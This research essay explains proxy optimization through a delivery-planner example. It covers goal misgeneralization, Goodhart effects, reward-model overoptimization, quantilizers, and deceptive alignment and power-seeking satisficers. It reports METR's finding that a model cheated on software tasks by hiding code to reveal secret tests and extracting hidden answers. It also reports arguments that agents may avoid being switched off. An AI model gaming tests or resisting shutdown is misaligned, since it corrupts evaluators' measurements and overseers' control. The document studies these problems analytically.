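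Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in five older models across more than 1,300 small tasks. Discouraging prompts reliably reduced performance and effort, while encouraging ones, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. One discouraging prompt told the model that there was no point in trying hard. This is close to an instruction not to try hard, so a model that was just following instructions would do worse too. The models' ratings of their own motivation also correlated with their performance (0.33 to 0.41), but this may partly reflect ability, since a model may give low ratings to tasks it can't do, such as counting to a billion.

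These experiments let us test whether a system is "not trying", in the sense that it does worse than its demonstrated ability allows and a change of instructions closes some of the gap. They can't establish that the system wants anything. PostgreSQL's query planner also meets this test if someone has set a low threshold for switching to its quicker, rougher search. It finds better plans when the threshold is raised, but we wouldn't conclude that it had lacked motivation before.

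## What an agent that uses a proxy is optimizing

Planner C has never been short of time or effort. Every morning it hands in the shortest of the 1,024 delivery plans, which ranks 128th by true value. To decide whether C is a poor optimizer of value or a perfect optimizer of distance, we need to know why it goes by distance. C could be any of three planners:

- The shortcut planner wants the most valuable plan. It can't work out the true value of every plan before the vans leave, so it uses distance, which is quick to compute and usually goes along with value. If it learned that the shortest route was damaging goods, it would stop relying on distance.
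- The distance planner wants the shortest plan and nothing else. It may know perfectly well that the goods are getting damaged.
- The habit planner always sends the van to the nearest remaining customer. Its designers kept this rule because it used to give good plans, and on the company's usual map it also gives the shortest one. The planner never compares plans or adds up distances.

All three produce the same plan on the usual map, so the company can't tell from its records which one it has. Two changes would distinguish them.

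| Planner | It learns that the shortest route damages goods | On a new map, nearest-first no longer gives the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Looks for another route | Takes the shortest route |
| Distance | Keeps taking the shortest route | Takes the shortest route |
| Habit | Keeps going to the nearest customer | Keeps going to the nearest customer and drives further |

Distance is a proxy for the company's goal in all three cases, but only the shortcut planner uses it as a proxy for something the planner itself wants. The distance planner's goal is distance itself, and the habit planner doesn't care about total distance. "It optimizes a proxy" can therefore describe an agent that would welcome being told about a problem with the proxy or one that would ignore the information.

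### Habits that once served a goal

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky describes agents like the habit planner. The title comes from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides about individual organisms. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. The same taste now leads them to ice cream, in countries where extra calories do harm. Someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. We have these taste buds because ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants, but the taste buds don't adjust to a supermarket. Similarly, a toaster's designer wanted toast, but the toaster won't reshape itself if we push in a whole loaf.

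An adaptation isn't always like a fixed habit. Yudkowsky points out that a taste bud makes the organism want more food like the food it has just eaten, rather than fetching the food itself, and a person who wants chocolate can make elaborate plans to get some. This person is executing an adaptation with respect to genetic fitness, but may still pursue chocolate by searching, comparing options and correcting mistakes, much as the distance planner does. So calling someone an "adaptation-executer" rules out fitness as the goal but leaves open whether the adaptation is a reflex or a goal of its own.

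### The same plan under four definitions

Yudkowsky's measure of results can't distinguish the three planners, because they produce the same plan. Each gets C's 3 bits for true value and 10 bits for distance.

Under the definition that requires internal search, the distance planner is an optimizer of distance and the habit planner isn't an optimizer. The shortcut planner is harder to classify because it scores plans by distance but uses value to decide whether to keep using distance. We could reasonably call distance its objective when it chooses a plan and value its objective when it chooses a method, though the 2019 definition refers to only one objective.

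The result of Flint's test depends on what we disturb. If a bridge closes, the shortcut and distance planners find the shortest route still open. The habit planner still visits every customer, but perhaps by a longer route, so it may pass the test for the target "all parcels delivered" and fail it for "shortest route". We could instead disturb the connection between distance and value, for instance by loading the van with eggs on a day when the shortest road is full of potholes. Then only the shortcut planner can return to good plans, and only if it finds out about the potholes.

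On the predictive view, the usual mornings lead us to describe the shortcut planner wrongly, because "it wants the shortest distance" predicts its choices perfectly. The habit planner doesn't count as an optimizer under Yudkowsky's test if "go to the nearest customer next" is at least as short as a description that mentions a goal. To describe the shortcut planner correctly, we need either mornings when the shortest route isn't the most valuable one or an experiment like those of Kenton and colleagues, in which we change what short routes lead to and let the planner know.

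### Kinds of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem for mesa-optimizers, trained models that run a search of their own. They call such a model "pseudo-aligned" if it appears aligned with the base objective on its training data but optimizes something else. They distinguish three ways this can happen.

In proxy alignment, the model optimizes something causally linked to the base objective. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot does well in training. If it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust back on the floor and sweep again. The causal link can also run the other way. A robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor while that is the easiest way to get dust. If it finds that the soil in a potted plant is an easier source, it will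 vacuum that instead.

In approximate alignment, the model's objective is nearly the same function as the base objective, but the network can't represent the base objective exactly. Even the best possible version of the model would have some error in its goal. The delivery company's planner, for example, might have learned to count punctuality, fuel, drivers' hours and damage, but with slightly wrong weights.

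In suboptimality alignment, the model behaves well because of a defect in its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans diligently until it learns that this belief is false. Unlike Planner B, which would give better results with more time or skill, this robot would become less useful to its owner if it understood the world better.

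Hubinger later wrote in *More variations on pseudo-alignment* that the classification misses some important types, and he described two more. He still used the original classification heavily. It also includes deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

One reason to expect training to produce proxies is what Hubinger and colleagues call pre-computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain needs far less computation to avoid stubbing its toe. Similarly, a model that optimizes a good proxy can use its computing power to find better plans instead of working out each time what the base objective requires. The more complex the environment, the more computation this saves and the more proxies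 there are to choose from.

Training data may also fail to distinguish the two objectives. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model that optimizes for light and one that optimizes for button presses will both press the button as often as they can. A careful observer could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects models by their behavior, which is the same for both.

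### Experiments that separate the proxy from the goal

A proxy can come from the people who specify the goal or from what the system learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first case goal misspecification and the second goal misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. In misgeneralisation, the system learns to pursue something else even when the reward is correct.

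Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently, and appeared to be pursuing the goal of moving right. The coin still had some influence on them, because they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

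Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's world of keys and chests, where the agent gets a reward for opening chests and uses up one key on each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Barnett had expected roughly this behavior. Langosco and colleagues stress that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

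Their definition of misgeneralization uses the predictive view instead. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent hypothesis of Orseau and colleagues still predicts its behaviour better than the device hypothesis. In a small grid world, two policies failed to get the reward, but only one failed because of the goal it was pursuing. It went to where the goal used to be, and was counted as an agent with a probability of 99.99 per cent. The other policy had memorized one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and its probability of being an agent was 7 per cent.

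One CoinRun result makes it harder to say what the agent's goal was. The agent has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to positions by the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall passable. An actor that valued positions as the critic did would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 trials in which the actor reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. So the actor and the critic followed different proxies, much as the chess network's two outputs favored different moves.

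More varied training helps if it separates the proxy from the goal. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels didn't teach the agents to pursue the coin, but placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it.

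More recent work tries to choose such levels deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that tries to minimize an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward. In its version of keys and chests, a proxy that also rewards keys is hard to distinguish from the true goal on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, because it only leads the agent to pick up keys a little too early. The difference is clearer on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where an agent that has learned the proxy makes long detours for keys and opens the chests late. The agent's shortfalls are largest on these levels.

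Keys can mislead language models too. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested succeeded every time on grids where it needed a key to unlock a door. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time, less often than on the same task without a key. The instructions stated the goal, so the model didn't have to infer it from rewards. It could resemble the habit planner, or it might wrongly believe that the key would help. Telling the model explicitly that the key does nothing could help to distinguish these explanations.

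### Why harder search makes a proxy worse

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens. Demski and Garrabrant discuss these in *Embedded Agency* (2019), and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them.

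Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a basketball team picks players by height alone, it will get tall players, but not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the correlation held. Shorter routes may well be better among ordinary routes, but the very shortest goes down a flight of steps. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Customers may be happier on days when the vans return early, because light traffic causes both, but ordering the vans back early won't make customers happier. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people game the proxy, as when a customer gives a false address to look closer to the depot.

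To derive the regressional type, let V be an option's true value and N an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, and let the proxy be P = V + N. We want the expected true value of an option whose proxy score is p.

1. For any number b, consider V − bP, which is what remains of the value after we subtract b times the proxy. Because V and N are independent, its covariance with P is var(V) − b·(var(V) + var(N)).
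2. This covariance is zero when b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).
3. V − bP and P are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent. Learning the proxy score therefore doesn't change our expectation of V − bP, which is zero.
4. So the expected value of an option with score p is p · var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).

If value and noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. This also follows from symmetry, because value and noise then have the same distribution and each contributes, on average, half of any score.

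Now suppose an agent picks the option with the highest score, and both variances are 1. With 10 options, the winner scores 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1. With 1,000 options, it scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The larger search doubles the gap between score and value, but it also finds a better option. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise never makes extra search harmful on average.

Demski and Garrabrant think this type is the easiest to overcome, since we can use Bayes' rule to correct the scores. In the example, we would halve them all. This makes our expectations unbiased, but the same option still has the highest score. The correction changes the choice only if we know that some scores are noisier than others.

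### Heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on how the noise is distributed. An option worth 1 gets a score of s if its error is s − 1, while an option worth 0 gets that score if its error is s. How much more probable the score is for the better option therefore depends on how much more probable an error of s − 1 is than an error of s.

With normal noise of variance 1, the ratio of the two probabilities is e^(s − 1/2). This is about 12 at a score of 3 and over 13,000 at a score of 10, so higher scores are stronger evidence of quality. With exponential noise, whose probability density falls as e^(−x), the ratio is 2.7 at every score beyond 1, so raising the score further adds no evidence. With a power law whose density falls as 1/x⁴, the ratio is about 5 at a score of 3, 1.5 at 10 and 1.04 at 100. An enormous score is almost no evidence that the option is good, because huge errors are common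 enough to produce such a score whether or not it is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results about the correlation between measure and goal among options that score above a high cutoff on the measure. If goal and noise are both normal, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as the cutoff rises. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero once the cutoff is high enough, and the expected value of the goal stops rising. They use the term "weak" Goodhart for cases where optimizing the measure further is useless. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, which they call "strong" Goodhart. This happens because options just above the cutoff usually have some real quality, whereas those far above it owe their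 scores to luck.

This can reverse the benefit of searching. Suppose true values are normally distributed with variance 1 and the proxy is exact, except that one option in 1,000 has a data-entry error that adds 20 to its score. The table compares these errors, which have a variance of about 0.4, with normal noise of the same variance.

| Options searched | Expected value of the winner, normal noise | Expected value of the winner, rare large errors |
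|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 1.50 |

The proxy with rare errors is better when the agent examines only a few options. But an agent that examines 1,000 options will probably find one with an error, and will then choose it however bad it is. At 10,000 options the result improves slightly, because the agent can pick the best of about ten options with errors. If the errors followed a true power law, there would always be larger ones to find.

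The ordinary correlation between proxy and goal is 0.85 in both columns, so we can't use it to tell which column we are in. As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half of the options may be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. They add that the errors may not be independent of the goal. If the largest errors occur for the worst options, maximizing the proxy can do unlimited harm.

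### Harm without noise

A proxy can also fail when it measures something good without error. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy leaves out some of the features. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

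The best combination is x = y = 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone reduces beauty to zero, because any remaining beauty uses resources that could produce more happiness. It ends at x = 4.25, with a utility of 4.25. The agent has done harm if the world started at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but has made a slight improvement if it started at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4.

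Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which maximizing a proxy would become arbitrarily harmful. Neth objects that their theorem shows only that harm would occur if some omitted feature could fall far enough, and that the condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible level. His more direct condition, "Actual Balance", requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The start at 3 and 3 satisfies this condition, but the start at 2 and 2 doesn't. When Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than leaving them alone.

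Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for decision theory. A utility function that captures everything we value is too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to use will leave something out. Maximizing a utility function is therefore either impossible in practice or eventually harmful.

This is stronger than the usual saying that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target, because the harm doesn't require noise, cheating or a mistaken correlation. It is also weaker, since it concerns only the long run and agents that push a fixed proxy to its maximum. Neth accepts that proxies can improve matters in the short run and that we often have nothing better. His argument that the omitted features go to their minimum also assumes that an agent can always trade a little of one feature for a little of another. Planner C can't make such trades because it picks from a fixed list,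 and the plan it picks is better than seven-eighths of the others.

Neth also gives a way to judge whether a proxy is worth using, by comparing the value it loses with the value used up in pursuing the real goal. Suppose again that value falls by one unit from each plan to the next, and that checking a plan's true value uses up a quarter of a unit. C loses 127 units by taking plan 128. Checking all 1,024 plans would use up 256, so C's proxy is better than an exhaustive search, provided that computing distances uses up nothing. But B's partial search loses only about 31 units in total, so C could have a good reason to use a proxy and still have chosen the wrong method.

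In Neth's model, an optimizer imposes the proxy on the world, so the model explains when we should worry about the result. It doesn't distinguish the shortcut planner from the distance planner, except that only the shortcut planner has a reason of its own to stop when true value starts to fall.

### Over-optimization in language models

Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimizing heavily for this proxy, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

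The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fits the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.5, for example, the gain would peak at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and disappear by the time d reached 7.4. Larger language models gained less from the optimization, but over-optimized by about as much.

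The same curve appears even without a separate proxy. Direct alignment methods train a language model on people's preferences without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) judged these models by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers, and found that the formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. So a system can over-optimize a proxy that nobody wrote down as an objective, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires an explicit objective.

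The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Here M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the permitted divergence from the original model.

The proposed explanation is a simple selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The data contain no information about an answer that appears in no comparison, so its expected reward is the average. Any gain must therefore come from the answers that do appear. There are at most 2M of these, and the best of 2M normal draws is at most about σ·√(2·log 2M) above the average. If K is much larger than log M, the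 extra freedom can't add to this gain, and the model risks exploiting errors in the proxy. If K is smaller, some of the data is wasted.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It also implies that adding data helps only slowly. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. As in the earlier work, the gold standard is itself a model, so these experiments measure how far one model's judgements diverge from another's. Human judges may make errors of a different kind. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, the mildest case in the previous calculations.

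### Ability depends on the assumed objective

Tests of ability are also proxies, and a model can score high on one without doing what the testers intended. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR 2026). METR reports a "time horizon", which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time.

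GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how these attempts are scored.

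| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the objective is to solve the task within the rules. Counting cheating as success assumes that the objective is to pass by any means, and gives a result far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids choosing between these objectives, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

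Planner C's scores for value and distance differ for the same reason. Both of C's scores are exact once we have chosen a ranking, but the lowest of METR's estimates could still be an inaccurate measure of the model's ability. If the model cheated on a task that it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability.

The cheating also doesn't show which kind of planner C the model resembles. The model may pursue the score for its own sake, repeat a habit that earned rewards in training, or try to do what the user wants but misjudge which methods the task allows. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. Clarifying the rules would therefore be a useful test, since a model that had only misunderstood them should then stop cheating.

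## Agents designed to stop short of the best

Planner C got into trouble by maximizing distance. Planner D instead picks a plan at random each morning from the best 64 of the 1,024, and has no preference among those 64. Some AI safety researchers want to build agents like D, because an agent with a flawed objective is less likely to do harm if it doesn't push that objective to its limit. But D could replace itself with a maximizer, and it might already be maximizing something other than value.

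### What a threshold leaves open

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. Planner D fits this definition if the threshold is the value of plan 64, but so do planner A, which takes plan 1, and a planner that takes plan 64 every day. The definition excludes 960 plans but doesn't specify how to choose among the rest, so we need a second rule to predict a satisficer's behaviour. Simon's agents stop at the first acceptable option they find. A planner that instead chose whichever acceptable plan was quickest to prepare would be a maximizer of speed, subject to a minimum value.

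*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to maximizing, because a satisficer aims for a range of outcomes and behaves differently once it reaches that range. In the paper's simple model of such an agent, the total expected loss compared with always choosing the best option stays finite under certain conditions, however long the agent runs. With a fixed list of options, the agent therefore eventually chooses the best one almost every time. A threshold can easily have this effect. If D's threshold lay between the values of plans 1 and 2, only plan 1 would pass.

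Uncertain results make the threshold harder to apply. Suppose the company needs to deliver 500 parcels by evening. One planner accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of doing so, while another chooses the plan with the highest chance. The second planner is an expected utility maximizer whose utility is 1 if at least 500 parcels arrive by evening and 0 if they don't. A 501st parcel adds nothing to its utility, but moving from a 99 per cent chance to 99.9 per cent raises its expected utility by 0.009.

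If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and each spare van halves it, four vans reduce it to about 0.06 per cent, and a fifth still helps. The planner will keep adding vans, and perhaps guards and people to recount the parcels, as long as any doubt remains. We can stop this by subtracting some utility for each van, say 0.001 units. The third van is then still worth adding, because it reduces the chance of failure by 0.00125, but the fourth isn't, because it reduces it by only 0.000625. But this limits only the side effects that somebody remembered to include in the utility function.

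### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

The planner that accepts any 99 per cent plan has no reason to keep adding vans, but Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that such an agent may still turn itself into a maximizer. It may be able to rewrite itself as a maximizer of the same utility function, or hand the job to one. Either option is acceptable if the maximizer would pass the threshold, which it usually will. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same problem and notes that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. If the threshold is hard to reach, building a maximizer may be one of the few options that pass.

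The argument assumes that the agent is able to build a maximizer, that the plan to build one still passes the threshold after accounting for the resources it uses, and that nothing in the agent's rules counts against it. Even then, the argument shows only that the agent may build one. Whether it does so depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. Suppose "hire planner A permanently" is one of D's 64 acceptable plans. D has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing it on any one morning, but over 250 working days the chance that it hires A at some point is 98 per cent. A satisficer that always chose the acceptable plan closest to yesterday's might never hire A.

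### Why satisficers might seek power

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that satisficers tend to seek power even if they never build a maximizer. He imagines a robot that can have either cherries or one fruit from a group of apples and bananas. The robot picks at random among the fruits whose utility passes its threshold. If exactly one fruit passes, there are six ways to assign the same three utilities to the fruits. Cherries pass in two of them, and apples or bananas pass in four, so most versions of the robot's utility function lead it to the larger group.

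The cherries can also stand for being switched off, and the larger group for 1,000 outcomes that the agent can reach only if it stays on. Averaged over every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the 1,001 outcomes, the satisficer chooses to be switched off with a probability of 1/1,001, provided at least one outcome passes. The average is the same for a maximizer, for an agent that seeks the worst outcome, and for one that wants an outcome worth exactly some amount. All four have a version of the retargetability that Flint described, in that swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps the chances of choosing them. Turner therefore thinks the risk comes less from maximizing too hard than from choosing by expected utility at all.

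The argument requires an agent that can bring about the outcome it chooses. In the video game Pac-Man, pressing buttons at random soon gets the player killed. But most of the game's possible endings require surviving the first level, so an agent that picked an ending at random and pursued it competently would usually have to stay alive. The larger set of outcomes must also contain copies of the smaller set, which we can match to it by swapping labels. Finally, the agent must choose by expected utility, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that imitates people.

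Turner's result also counts all the reassigned utility functions equally, but designers don't pick utility functions by shuffling them. The result is a reason to worry about a satisficer whose utility function we don't understand. If we know that D cares only about today's parcels, we can work out directly whether it would benefit from more power.

### Quantilizers and their bound

MIRI's researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a more exact version of satisficing. It chooses an action in four steps:

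1. It starts with a base distribution p, which gives each action a probability. This might be how likely a human would be to take that action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of q.
4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it takes the best action the base distribution ever produces. D is a quantilizer with q = 1/16 and a uniform base, since it picks from the top 64 of 1,024 equally likely plans.

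So far D has ranked plans by true value, but real rankings leave things out. Suppose from now on that each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a proof along these lines, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a:

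1. For actions above the cutoff, Q(a) = p(a)/q. An action that falls across the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is at most p(a)/q. Actions below the cutoff get zero. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action.
2. Since c(a) isn't negative, we can multiply both sides by it to get Q(a)·c(a) ≤ p(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

D's expected hidden damage is at most 16 times that of a random pick. Suppose one of the 1,024 plans does 1,024 units of hidden damage and the others do none, so a random pick does 1 unit on average. If the harmful plan is among the top 64, D picks it one day in 64 and does 16 units a day on average, which is exactly the limit. If the harmful plan ranks first, planner A picks it every day and does 1,024 units each time.

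Planner B gets a similar guarantee by accident. If it checks 63 of the 1,024 plans in random order and takes the best, the probability that it takes any given plan is at most 63/1,024, because it can only take a plan it has checked. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most 63 times that of a random pick. This guarantee would weaken if B had another hour to check more plans, whereas D's bound doesn't depend on how fast D works.

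*Explained simply* treats Taylor's optimality theorem as more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy. If all we know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps its expected value within some limit, no other method can get more reward for the same worst-case expected cost. Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a looser restriction, a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. This penalty limits an average, so it can allow a large increase in the probability of a single action. If the original model would do something disastrous one time in a million, and the trained model does it one time in ten but otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is only about 1.5 bits. D has a larger divergence from a random pick, 4 bits, but never makes any plan more than 16 times as likely as a random pick would.

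The bound also helps with Armstrong's problem. MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If a human dispatcher would hire a maximizer on one morning in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 and the dispatcher's habits as its base would do so on at most 16 mornings in a million. The chance that it hires one within 250 working days is at most 0.4 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for D.

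### Where the bound gives little protection

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the base causes a disaster once in ten tries, a limit of 16 times that probability exceeds 1 and so gives no protection. A uniform base is also a poor choice when most possible actions are strange, and Turner's argument applies to quantilizers that use one.

Human behaviour is a more promising base, but it is hard to turn into a distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, which produces new examples like those in its data. Suppose a very good model predicts with 99 per cent confidence which plan the dispatcher will choose. Even if every other plan is better, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 will take the predicted plan at least 84 per cent of the time. A worse model would produce more varied plans, but the variety would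 come from the model's errors rather than the dispatcher's judgement.

The share q is also hard to choose. In the earlier example of a proxy with rare large errors, one option in 1,000 had 20 added to its score by mistake. The table shows the average true value of a quantilizer's pick from a very long list of such options, with a uniform base.

| Share q | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
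| 1/16 | 1.94 |
| 1/100 | 2.43 |
| 1/500 | 1.68 |
| 1/1,000 | 0 |

If q is too large, the quantilizer accepts too many mediocre options. If q is 1/1,000, it accepts only the errors. An agent could instead pick any option that scores within, say, 10 per cent of the highest score. This avoids mediocre options, but in this example the agent would pick only errors.

Hidden benefits also weaken the bound. Drivers might often help housebound customers, which the company's ranking doesn't count. This benefit could offset a hidden harm in the drivers' usual plans, so those plans would look harmless on average. The top-ranked plans could still keep the harm and drop the benefit. Carey assumes that the hidden effects average at least −k under the base distribution and that no action has a hidden benefit above c. The quantilizer's hidden effects then average at least −k/q − c(1 − q)/q. With k = 1, this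 lower bound for D is −16 if there are no hidden benefits and −31 if they can reach 1. If hidden benefits have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Quantilizing can also give less protection when it is used repeatedly. If the harm on each day depends only on that day's plan, the limit of 16 still applies to the week's total. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of five days' plans, each of which may look ordinary, daily quantilizing can make that combination 16^5 (about a million) times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over complete weekly schedules restores the limit of 16 but leaves an average factor of only 1.74 per day for improving on the base. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions, assuming that harms are independent. It gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the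 problem, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a two-dimensional robot had to hop forward without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the human attempts that scored highest on the flawed reward, and compared them with agents that imitated all the attempts and agents that maximized the flawed reward.

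The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when q was 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game. The difference between tasks may be due to the amount of data, since the top 1 per cent was about 38 attempts in the hopping task but only 4 in pinball.

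### Soft optimization and aspirations

Quantilizing is one kind of soft optimization, which is any method that balances the benefits and risks of optimization by limiting how strongly an agent optimizes. Some researchers would like to calculate the limit from the quality of the proxy instead of choosing q by hand, so that an agent could search harder as its proxy improved without worse Goodhart effects. But the agent would still be somewhat more likely to select options that the proxy overrates, and developers would have to agree to limit the optimization they build into their systems.

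Aspiration-based designs are meant to avoid the utility function that quantilizers still use to rank actions. In the simplest version, the agent's goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. A satisficer with a minimum of three apples would accept bringing home as many as possible, but an agent that aims for an average of exactly three would not.

An agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions can meet any target between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve. The easiest way to prove this is to let the agent toss a weighted coin to decide whether to minimize or maximize the quantity, with the weights chosen to give the right average. This means an agent can meet a moderate target by causing extreme outcomes. A planner would also get D's average rank of 32.5 by taking plan 1 on about 97 per cent of mornings and plan 1,024 on the rest. An agent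 with a target for the Earth's temperature might likewise choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

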